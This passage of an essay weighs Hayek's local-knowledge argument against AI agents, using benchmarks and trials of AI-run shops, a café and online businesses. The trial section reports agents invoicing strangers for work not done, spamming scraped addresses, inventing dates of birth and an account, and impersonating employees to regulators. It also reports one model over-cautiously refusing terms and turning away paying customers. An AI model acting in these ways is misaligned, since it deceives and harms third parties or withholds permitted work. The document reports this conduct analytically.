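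Tests in a single language can also miss what a model knows. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in 13 locales, each with its own language, using general and culturally specific questions in both English and the local language. A model may do worse in Nepali because it reads Nepali badly, even if being asked in Nepali helps it recall what it knows about Nepal. The difference between its local-language and English scores on general questions measures the reading problem. Subtracting this from the same difference on culturally specific questions leaves the advantage of asking in the local language.

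For Telugu and Nepali, the two languages with the least digital text, the average gap on general questions was −1.22 on a logarithmic scale of ability, so a model that would answer a question correctly half the time in English would do so only about 23 per cent of the time in the local language. On local questions the gap was only −0.27, which would lower 50 per cent to about 43. The difference, 0.95, is the hidden advantage. It favoured the local language in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and locale, and for the strongest commercial models it usually appeared in the raw scores too.

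The calculation assumes that a translated question is exactly as hard as the original. Native speakers checked the translations, but a local term can lose its associations in English, which may explain some of the measured advantage. Either way, an agent dealing with a town in Poland should probably ask itself some of its questions in Polish.

Tests with photographs suggest that models also have local knowledge that quiz questions miss. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander gave OpenAI's o3 model a picture of a rocky slope near Gorak Shep, a settlement close to Everest, and the model named the area correctly. It had presumably learned which rock, light and vegetation go with which places, much as Polanyi's witness could recognise a face without being able to describe it. But a few pictures chosen by one person can't establish the model's average accuracy,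 and recognising a place doesn't give an agent other local facts, such as who owns the land.

### Answering from memory and from a page

Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, show how much difference a single page can make. The Cantonese and Bavarian editions of Wikipedia are much smaller than the Mandarin and German ones. Annotators looked for facts that appeared in the opening section of a Cantonese or Bavarian article but not in the opening of its Mandarin or German counterpart. They wrote 294 questions in Mandarin and 178 in German about these facts. Pei and colleagues then tested six open models on the questions.

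| What gpt-oss-120b had to work with | Cantonese facts, % correct | Bavarian facts, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 20 | 23 |
| Opening of the Mandarin or German article | 33 | 27 |
| Opening of the Cantonese or Bavarian article | 89 | 74 |

One question was how the Hiatamadl, a folk dance, got its name. Without the Bavarian page, another model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrongly answered that the name came from the dialect around Vienna and meant something like "here we dance". With the German page, it gave a different false origin, a dance of "hill girls". With the Bavarian page, it correctly named the song the dance is named after.

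Fewer than half of the articles were about the region where people speak the language. Others covered topics such as Japanese footballers, so the test partly measures knowledge of obscure facts in general, though the regional articles were no harder than the rest. Pei and colleagues also gave the models a passage from the right article, but the models improved only slightly when the answer came later in the article.

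An agent that doesn't know a fact can look it up in a few seconds if the fact is on a page it can find. Examples include the listing for an empty warehouse and the name of a folk dance.

Other facts are online but hard to find. A county newsletter may exist only as a scanned file, a forum thread may use a nickname for the street, and finding a total may require adding figures from several municipal reports. Gao and colleagues drew many of their questions from sources like these, which search engines index incompletely. That may be why search helped their models much less than a supplied page helped those of Pei and colleagues. Better and more patient searching should find more of these facts, and a resident who reads the forum every day already knows them.

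None of these tests can measure knowledge of facts that nobody has written down, such as the length of the wire in Collins's laser before anyone knew it mattered, or what is on a shop's shelves this morning. A test needs an answer key, and the researchers took theirs from written sources. The scores measure how well models know the documented part of a place, but not how much is undocumented. An agent can learn an unwritten fact only by observing it or from someone who knows it, possibly the user who gave it the job.

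### Guessing

An agent will look something up or ask somebody only if it notices that it doesn't know. In the county test, GPT-4o answered 40 per cent of the numerical questions and left the rest blank or gave the answer as unknown. Its successor, GPT-4.1, answered all of them with the same accuracy, 6.2 per cent, and gave no sign when it was wrong.

More recent models differ widely in how often they guess on questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this rate with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it had reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The test isn't specifically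 about places, and a model could rarely guess while knowing very little. But the range suggests that developers can reduce guessing considerably, even where they can't supply the missing facts.

Wrong answers about obscure things are also hard to spot. Smith and colleagues found that the smallest models reused obvious templates, and one model named an author called Smith for all 24 topics. Larger models more often named a real paper but got the year, the journal or a co-author wrong. A model can make the same kind of mistake about a local fact, such as naming the right office but giving last year's head of it.

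Suppose an agent needs a permit for the warehouse. If it realizes it doesn't know who issues permits, it calls the town hall and loses ten minutes. If it is confidently wrong, it may send its plans to an official with no say in the decision, miss the deadline, and show locals that it doesn't know the town.

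## Does AI overcome Hayek's argument about local knowledge?

In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a socialist planning board could run an economy efficiently if it had enough information. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) replied that no board could ever have it, because economies depend on local knowledge, such as what a clerk who issues warehouse permits knows and an outsider can find out only by asking. Economists who ask whether AI could direct a firm or a country still begin with his essay.

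### What Hayek argued in 1945

Hayek argued that knowledge of people's preferences and the available resources is scattered among millions of people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. He granted that if one mind had all of it, deciding how to use the resources would be a matter of pure logic. A panel of experts might know the scientific part, the general rules, but it could not know the circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is half idle or who has surplus stock when a delivery fails. Hayek's examples of people who use such local knowledge include a shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers (cargo ships without a fixed route), an estate agent who knows almost nothing except temporary opportunities, and an arbitrageur who profits from differences between local prices.

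Most local facts are easy to state, but they are hard for a planner to use, mainly because they keep changing. Hayek thought economic problems arise only from change, as when one supplier fails to deliver and another has to step in at once. A plan that could stay in force for ten years would be much easier to draw up.

He also wrote that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because making a statistic means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details. A table of empty warehouse space in Gdańsk doesn't show that the cheapest building has no loading bay. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". But his reason doesn't rule out recording the details individually, and a planner who could read every record would not need to lump anything together.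 Modern databases therefore weaken his argument on this point.

The man on the spot has the opposite problem, since he knows his own surroundings but little about the rest of the world. Hayek's answer was the price system. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and people who use tin economise on it. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so the users of those economise too. Hardly any of them need to know what happened to the tin. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching a few dials. He thought most people would adjust in the right direction, though not perfectly.

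### Too much to process, hard to state, or not yet known

Hayek's work contains three claims that people often run together, and AI affects each of them differently.

One reason for thinking that AI couldn't plan an economy is that an economy produces more information than any single mind can process. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on capitalism, gives a formal version of this argument. A realistic plan includes all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a steelworks, which make planning an integer programming problem. Nobody knows a method that finds the best solution to every large problem of this type in a reasonable time. But the paper also describes the market as only an approximation, and it doesn't argue that this difficulty would make a plan worse than the market. A planner could settle for an approximation too, and faster computers and better algorithms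 would improve it. The amount of information is therefore the weakest reason for thinking that AI couldn't plan.

In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (translated 2002), Hayek developed another claim, that people cannot report some of what they know. He argued that people often could not describe their most useful abilities to a government agency. Much of what they have is an ability to notice certain conditions, which they can use well only when prices show them what is worth looking for. This is close to Polanyi's point about the cyclist, applied to business. A machine may still learn such an ability from examples, but only if its use leaves a record. When a grocer glances at a queue and opens a second till, the records show that the till opened but not what he saw.

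Hayek's third claim is that some relevant facts don't exist, or nobody knows them, until people act and compete. Firms have to compete to find out which goods are scarce, and even which things are goods at all, just as runners have to race to find out who will win. The economist Lynne Kiesling gives an example in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* (2023). Most people don't know what they would pay for a can of sparkling water until they are in an airport choosing between a free fountain and a $1.99 can, or have just walked five miles on a hot day. Before then, a planner with complete records and unlimited computing power wouldn't know what they would pay either.

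This seems to be the best of the three arguments against central planning, but it only rules out knowing the answer without experimenting. A company can sell cans at several airports at different prices and see what happens, and so can an AI agent that runs a company. *Crisis without Collapse* adds that an AI planner would have learned from a record of choices people made in markets, with limited money to spend. If the planner then abolished the markets, the record would go out of date. This is a good reason for a planner to keep markets, but it doesn't stop an AI from using the record while markets continue.

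In the same lecture Hayek conceded that an economy could produce more if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were in one place, ready to enter into a computer. He thought it unfair to compare markets with that ideal because there was no known way to gather all the knowledge in one place.

### The model of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what would follow if AI made local knowledge transferable. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. The cafés are physical assets, and each manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood is an information asset that may or may not be transferable. The three parties first agree on who owns the cafés. Then each puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what local people like to eat. Finally, they divide the earnings.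 The best form of ownership is the one that produces the largest total surplus by giving people good reasons to make the effort.

They divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it would add if the parties arrived one at a time in random order. In half of the possible orders, a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone, because the managers can't join forces without headquarters. In a sixth, she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and in the remaining third she comes last and completes the group. A manager who owns nothing would earn nothing alone, but one who owns her café has something to fall back on, and extra effort makes it more valuable.

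The result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, measures how much more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could realise without headquarters. If local knowledge is no obstacle, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's first proposition is that central ownership produces a larger surplus whenever

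λ > 1 + 3α

Suppose α = 0.2 and a manager's extra effort adds £60 to what she and headquarters can earn together from her café. Alone, she could realise a fifth of that, or £12. If she owns the café, her reward is a sixth of £60 plus half of £12, or £16. If headquarters owns both cafés, her reward is a sixth of £60 multiplied by λ, or £10 × λ. (The credit for completing the group is the same in both cases, so it drops out.) Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ exceeds 1.6. With no local autonomy (α = 0), any coordination gain is enough, and with α = 0.5 the threshold rises to 2.5. Exceeding the threshold is enough to make central ownership better, but it can also be better when λ is somewhat below the threshold, because headquarters works harder too when it owns the cafés.

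The second proposition covers the situation Hayek described. The manager's knowledge stays in her head under any contract, and nobody can make money from the café without it. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager works with it, the other café earns nothing and there is nothing to coordinate. The manager's reward is therefore £10 under central ownership, however large λ is, compared with £16 if she owns the café. Headquarters has the same incentive either way, so the surplus is larger when the managers own the cafés.

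If λ is 1.8 and AI makes the manager's knowledge transferable, headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, so the first proposition applies again. The manager's reward under central ownership rises from £10 to £18, which is more than the £16 she would get as an owner, and the best arrangement switches from local to central. The benefits of coordination existed before, but headquarters could not obtain them while the manager's knowledge was not transferable.

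Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to cover limits on how much information headquarters can process. With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can keep track of only five of them needs a coordination gain of about 2.5 before central ownership is sure to be better. If AI lets it keep track of all ten, a gain of about 1.24 is enough. They admit transferable knowledge can also favour local ownership, because headquarters could pass its expertise to the managers. But they expect centralisation where coordination matters a lot and managers can do little alone.

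### The early evidence

AI can make local knowledge transferable by reading scanned archives, learning from recordings of skilled people at work, and finding patterns that nobody had noticed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that a shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customer loved peppermint ice cream, but that software reading Walmart's till data can now let the executive know better than the shopkeeper.

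Their clearest cases come from retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote, when to call in extra staff and when to give out free samples. Shop managers were expected to carry out the plan. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales and employment held by single-shop businesses fell from about half to about a third. The four largest retail firms' share of the market has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent now. Other studies have found that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger.

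Most of this happened before language models existed. It shows that cheap data and communication can move decisions to the centre, at least when the product is as standard as a biscuit. It is much weaker evidence about knowledge that managers find hard to put into words. Large chains also grew for other reasons, such as their bargaining power with suppliers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They also list decisions that may stay local, including those that involve rare cases, depend on reading a customer's face or legally require a human. Shops run entirely by AI agents are a more direct test.

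### How other economists answer

Daron Acemoglu discussed planning by AI in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, two years before the model appeared. He stressed that Hayek was concerned with adapting to change and creating new information, as well as with using what people already know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model covers part of this, because a manager creates information by studying her neighbourhood, and ownership affects how hard she tries. But nothing unexpected happens in the model. The gains from coordination stay the same after the parties choose an owner, whereas a new competitor might open across the street from a real café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that local decisions may work better in turbulent times, but they don't include turbulence in their equations.

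Acemoglu also quoted the line about statistics and inferred that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle dispersed information. Hayek's reason doesn't support so strong a claim, since a language model can read individual records without averaging them. His point about creating information has held up better. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which people who work out their own problems also add a little to what the community knows. In the model, people put less effort into this if AI agents supply the answers. An AI that relied on what people had worked out could then reduce its own supply of new knowledge.

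Acemoglu also makes an argument unrelated to efficiency. He points out that when about five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s, Stalin had not miscalculated. Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible. This doesn't refute a model of who should own a café, but it matters a great deal for power, because taking an economy's grain requires far less local knowledge than running the economy well for the people in it. Even if Hayek was right about planning, his argument may give little protection against a ruler who doesn't care how well the economy works.

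In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that prediction isn't discovery, and that a simulated price isn't a market price because nobody stands to gain or lose money on it. These are objections to replacing markets, which a café chain doesn't do. Zou accepts that AI may improve planning within firms as long as they compete in a market.

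His objection about truthful reporting weakens the model more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat transferability as a matter of technology, so that once AI can write the knowledge down, headquarters can have it. But a manager who expects headquarters to use her knowledge to replace her has a reason to withhold some of it. She may also work towards whatever the software measures, for example by reducing recorded waste while the bread gets worse. The till's sales records don't depend on her honesty, so headquarters can still learn a lot without her. But it needs her cooperation to learn the facts that no machine records, and those are what give her an advantage.

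Economists of the Austrian school, which follows Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, have a different reply. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) argues that planning inside a firm works only because there are markets outside it. For example, a car company can tell whether its engine division makes money because other firms buy and sell engines. Murray Rothbard inferred that this limits the size of firms, since a company that owned every producer of some part would have no outside price for judging that part's cost. This upper limit on centralisation is high enough that firms could still get larger, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict.

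Davidson's historical example supports his case less than he thinks. General Motors had built elaborate central controls, but when sales fell in 1924 its managers discovered that they had no reliable figures for how many cars customers were buying. Davidson takes this to show that a firm needs information from outside markets. But Alfred Sloan, who ran the company, solved the problem by collecting more local facts centrally. He made dealers report their sales and paid another firm for data on new registrations.

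Davidson also claims that AI can only look backward because its training data come from the past. That argument was doubtful in 2024 and is poor now. A shopkeeper's experience also comes from the past, and an AI agent can try a new price tomorrow and learn from the result. Kiesling makes the more basic objection that no amount of computing can overcome people's lack of access to one another's minds. A planner who wanted to satisfy everyone would need something like that access, but a firm only needs to predict its customers' behavior slightly better than its rivals do.

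The philosopher Emanuele Martinelli writes in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (2024) that the debate over economic planning has revived partly because neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle. If he is right, the practical question is how much of an economy an AI could run, and how well.

### Planning an economy and competing in one

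Hayek argued against having a planner direct a whole economy without genuine market prices. An AI agent that competes inside a market can use those prices like anyone else. If warehouse rents in Gdańsk double, the agent can look in Gdynia without knowing whether the cause was a new factory or a fire. Hayek marveled that prices let people act sensibly while knowing so little, and prices help software as much as they help a human newcomer.

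AI agents already have some access to markets. In May 2026, the trading platform Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts, as the economist Spyros Galanis notes in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026). Galanis also cites a finding that hedge funds using generative AI earn 2 to 4 percentage points more a year than funds that don't, after standard risk adjustments, though this may be because better-run funds adopted it first.

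Making money from a price often requires the harder skill of working out what other traders must know. Galanis tested this skill by giving groups of three AI agents separate clues to a yes-or-no question and letting them trade a security that paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Together the clues settled the question, so a market that worked perfectly would have ended with a price at or near the security's correct value. In January 2026 he ran 1,772 such markets with eight models. In the two easier versions, the price in the typical market implied a probability of almost 1 for the right answer. That probability was 0.73 in a harder version and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest, where traders had to reason about what others knew about what others knew.

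Galanis repeated the test in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. There, they were less often confidently wrong and more often stayed near 0.5. People in similar experiments also rarely manage more than two steps of such reasoning. The models tested are no longer the best available. All the traders in each market were AI agents, so the results don't show how one agent would do among human traders. They do suggest that in early 2026 AI had no clear advantage at reading other people's knowledge from prices.

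Prices alone can't give an AI agent an advantage over its rivals, because they see the same prices. Hayek's shipper and estate agent made a living from facts that prices didn't yet reflect, and local people would still have that advantage. But an AI agent can choose to compete only in trades where the important facts are available digitally, so Hayek's arbitrageur would be much easier to compete with than his estate agent.

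An agent that succeeded might also grow in ways that human firms can't. Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest in *An Economy of AI Agents* that many of the limits on firm size come from human limitations. People communicate slowly and would often rather not work, whereas AI agents can share information almost instantly and developers could in principle design them not to shirk. They also warn that an agent may not pursue the goal its designers intended, so a large firm of agents might have its own management problems. If such a firm kept buying its suppliers, it would eventually reach Rothbard's limit and lose the prices it relied on, but it could have enormous influence long before then.

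Prices are also less useful to the agent when people are trying to stop it. Prices help a buyer who is dealing with willing sellers, but a landlord who distrusts the agent can refuse to rent to it at any price, and the agent will have to find out why in some other way.

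## What happens when AI agents run real businesses?

Since the spring of 2025, several companies have given AI agents real money and told them to run a shop, a café or an online business. This takes many kinds of situated knowledge at once, such as what the neighbours will buy, what is in the kitchen and which customers are lying. Running a business is still an easier test than a struggle for power, because suppliers and customers usually want a deal. Most of these businesses have lost money, though often for reasons that had little to do with local knowledge.

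### Project Vend

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the first trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. It lasted about a month in the spring of 2025, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. The agent could search the web and keep notes. Its email tool reached only Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and, unknown to the agent, also played the wholesalers.

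Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two when somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it paid, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At one point it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

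Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, that went much better. The business opened branches in New York and London and by the end had few loss-making weeks. Claudius now had a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. The models and the tools changed together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the improvement. A second agent, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive, probably didn't help. It cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled refunds, and it approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused.

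Employees could still fool both agents. One told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius believed it. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had won the job of chief executive. Anthropic later handed the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. They talked it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

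### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs had meanwhile put vending machines in the offices of other AI companies. There were seven by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents made all the business decisions, and people restocked the machines for a fee. In April 2026 the company moved on to businesses that depend on passers-by.

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the first of these, Andon Market, at $7,500 a month in Cow Hollow, a fashionable part of San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna stocked the shop with snacks, candles and books, and hired two full-time workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's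 own voice, gives only the agent's account of its work. It lists dozens of decisions a day about orders, prices, staff schedules and the website, and describes turning to a "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

The local news site SFGATE visited the shop in September 2026. According to Slashdot's headline for the story, the shop had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast. Rent alone would use up $100,000 in a little over 13 months, so the shop would have needed steady sales from the start.

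A café opened in Stockholm on 18 April 2026 with a budget of just over $21,000. Baristas made the coffee, and an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, did almost everything else. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and opened accounts with wholesalers (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). A newcomer to the city might have needed weeks to do the same.

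Mona did much worse at running the kitchen. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, and the staff put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Mona got a permit for outdoor seating through a police website, but its first application included a sketch of the street outside, which it had never seen, and the police sent it back.

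Willison objects that the suppliers and the police never agreed to take part. Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to undo a mistake. This matters for the evidence as well as the ethics, because some of what Mona achieved depended on strangers' patience.

Sales began well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that by May the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, with much of the money having gone to one-time setup costs. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) estimated 50 to 80 customers a day, many of them curious about the AI.

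Customers' curiosity seems to have worn off. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The spring figures therefore reflect the appeal of a café run by an AI more than how well the AI ran it. Andon Labs had also changed the model after two months, so the results come from more than one model.

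### Online businesses

If ignorance of physical surroundings were the main problem, agents should do much better at running online businesses, where they don't have to understand a kitchen or sketch a street.

In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the research company Bottleneck Labs gave an agent a computer and $350 and told it to grow an iPhone app business as much as possible in 24 hours. The agent made some sound changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

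The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. None earned any revenue, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from the forum Hacker News and spammed them. Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row.

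Andon Labs ran a more orderly trial with newer models at the end of November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and ran five online businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Each business's resources included an American bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited approaches to customers and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that people couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

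Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the sales and loss for each business. All 15 lost money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503 for a firm that made same-day funeral programmes. The averages below are calculated from those figures, and the revenue comes from Faisal.

| Model (five businesses each) | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
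| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did the least. Claude Fable 5.2 got much of its revenue from reports that builders need in order to show that a design meets the energy code. Writing these reports means applying published knowledge to details the customer supplies, which suits a language model very well.

Across its five businesses Fable spent about $1,710, mostly on advertising, to earn that $698. Of its ad clicks, 1.7 per cent led to purchases, against about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, with the same average order and no extra costs, it would have earned about $1,640 and almost broken even. Eleven sales at 1.7 per cent implies about 650 clicks, or an average of 130 per business. That is enough to suggest the shortfall was real, since 4 per cent would have meant about 26 sales,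 but far too few to rank the five ideas. The comparison is also a little unfair if the 4 per cent comes mainly from established sites, because a three-day-old firm had no reviews for customers to read.

### Simulated shops and freelance work

The same kinds of model do far better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the site. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned nothing from a real app, averaged $9,619. The comparison is limited because the simulation covers a year rather than a day, and a vending machine is a different business from an app.

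Freelance work shows a similar contrast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, roughly double the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. But later that month, Fable lost money on all five of its businesses.

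One explanation is that a brief or a simulation already contains the relevant facts. A freelance client has decided what the job is and described it. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 give the agent the addresses of the machine and the storeroom, the daily fee, and the requirement to collect cash by hand. Mona, by contrast, either was not given a list of the kitchen equipment or did not use the one it had.

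This explains only part of the difference. The simulated agent still has to find suppliers and discover their prices, and some suppliers quote absurd amounts or try to substitute different goods. But the simulation guarantees customers. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week, so a well-stocked machine with sensible prices will make sales. Likewise, a freelance project comes with a customer who has already agreed to pay for the work.

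The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, a harder simulation in which an agent runs an invented software company for 500 days. The agent starts with a million dollars and no customers, and it can query a database of 19 tables about the business. Only three models ended with more money than they began with, though all of them had far better information than any real founder. The others struggled to win customers and steer the company over a long period, and missing local facts can't have had much to do with it.

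### Why the businesses failed

The eggs are the clearest case of a missing local fact. Mona could not have learned from reading that this kitchen had no stove, but any barista could have said so in one message. Someone on the spot could also have prevented the mistakes with the tinned tomatoes and the sketch of the street by sending a sentence or a photograph. None of these facts was tacit, and the staff were glad to help, but the agent failed to ask them before it acted.

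Knowing a local fact didn't always help either. Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to an office fridge where it was free, and changed nothing after a customer pointed this out.

Other blunders involved laws that are widely published and easy to look up, but the agents hadn't noticed that there was anything to check. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

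Forgetting caused much of the café's waste. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press, as Landymore recounts, that Mona probably kept reordering supplies because its earlier orders had dropped out of its context. Claudius's discounts returned in much the same way. An agent that forgets its orders has lost information it already had, and a proper stock list would fix that. But forgetting also stops an agent from getting to know the area. A human manager who starts out ignorant of a neighbourhood improves every month by remembering what happened, and Yudkowsky's fast-learning newcomer can't do the same if it has to start again each week.

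Gullibility is more worrying for any claim about power, because opponents lie. Anthropic suspects that its models gave in so easily because their training rewards them for being helpful. If so, the cause is a disposition, which developers can change. A lack of situated knowledge probably contributed too. Someone who had worked in that office for a year would have known which colleagues liked to play tricks, much as Collins knew which physicists' emails to take seriously. But even without that history, an agent could have asked to see the votes before it announced a winner.

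The lack of customers did the most financial damage and is the hardest problem to classify. Part of the cause was ignorance of local demand. An experienced shopkeeper in Cow Hollow might have known that the area already had enough places to buy candles. Another part was the kind of knowledge that, on Hayek's account, nobody has until a business tries to sell something, and 77 hours is a short time to find out. The rest was a shortage of social capital. Human founders often make their first sales to friends, former colleagues, or people their friends refer, but an agent with a new email address has no such contacts.

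The agents also lacked legal standing, which more knowledge could not have given them. Andon Labs had to sign the leases and employ the staff. Mona could use the police website only because it didn't require BankID, Sweden's electronic identity. PYMNTS reports that Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, in effect using their standing without permission. In the online trial, some sign-up forms asked for a date of birth. Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, and Claude Fable 5.2 refused to.

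But people can easily give an agent standing. In August 2026, the Israeli news site ynet reported that an AI agent had fired a human employee in San Francisco. Such a dismissal takes effect because a company has agreed to carry out the agent's decisions, and the company could also overrule them.

Too much caution held back GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Faisal, it spent only $65 per business on advertising, would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and asked for human help 21 times in a trial that allowed none. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay. The models in the Bottleneck Labs trial were not cautious enough, and sent spam and false invoices. More local knowledge would not have changed either kind of behaviour.

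### Confounds

The trials didn't include people working under the same rules, so they can't show how far the agents fall short of human founders. Most people given $1,000 and 77 hours would probably have lost money too, since few new businesses make a profit in their first three days.

Each physical business is also a single case. Andon Market had an expensive lease, and a different street might have suited it better. Project Vend sold to people who worked for an AI company. They were harder to serve than ordinary customers because they enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper, but easier because they kept coming back. The online businesses opened in the run-up to Christmas, when some products sell unusually well and advertising is often expensive. Their reported losses exclude the cost of running the models, so the true losses were larger.

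The ban on unsolicited messages removed a common way for new firms to find buyers, but it probably made little difference to the agents' earnings. In the earlier Bottleneck Labs trial, the agents sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing from them.

### What has improved

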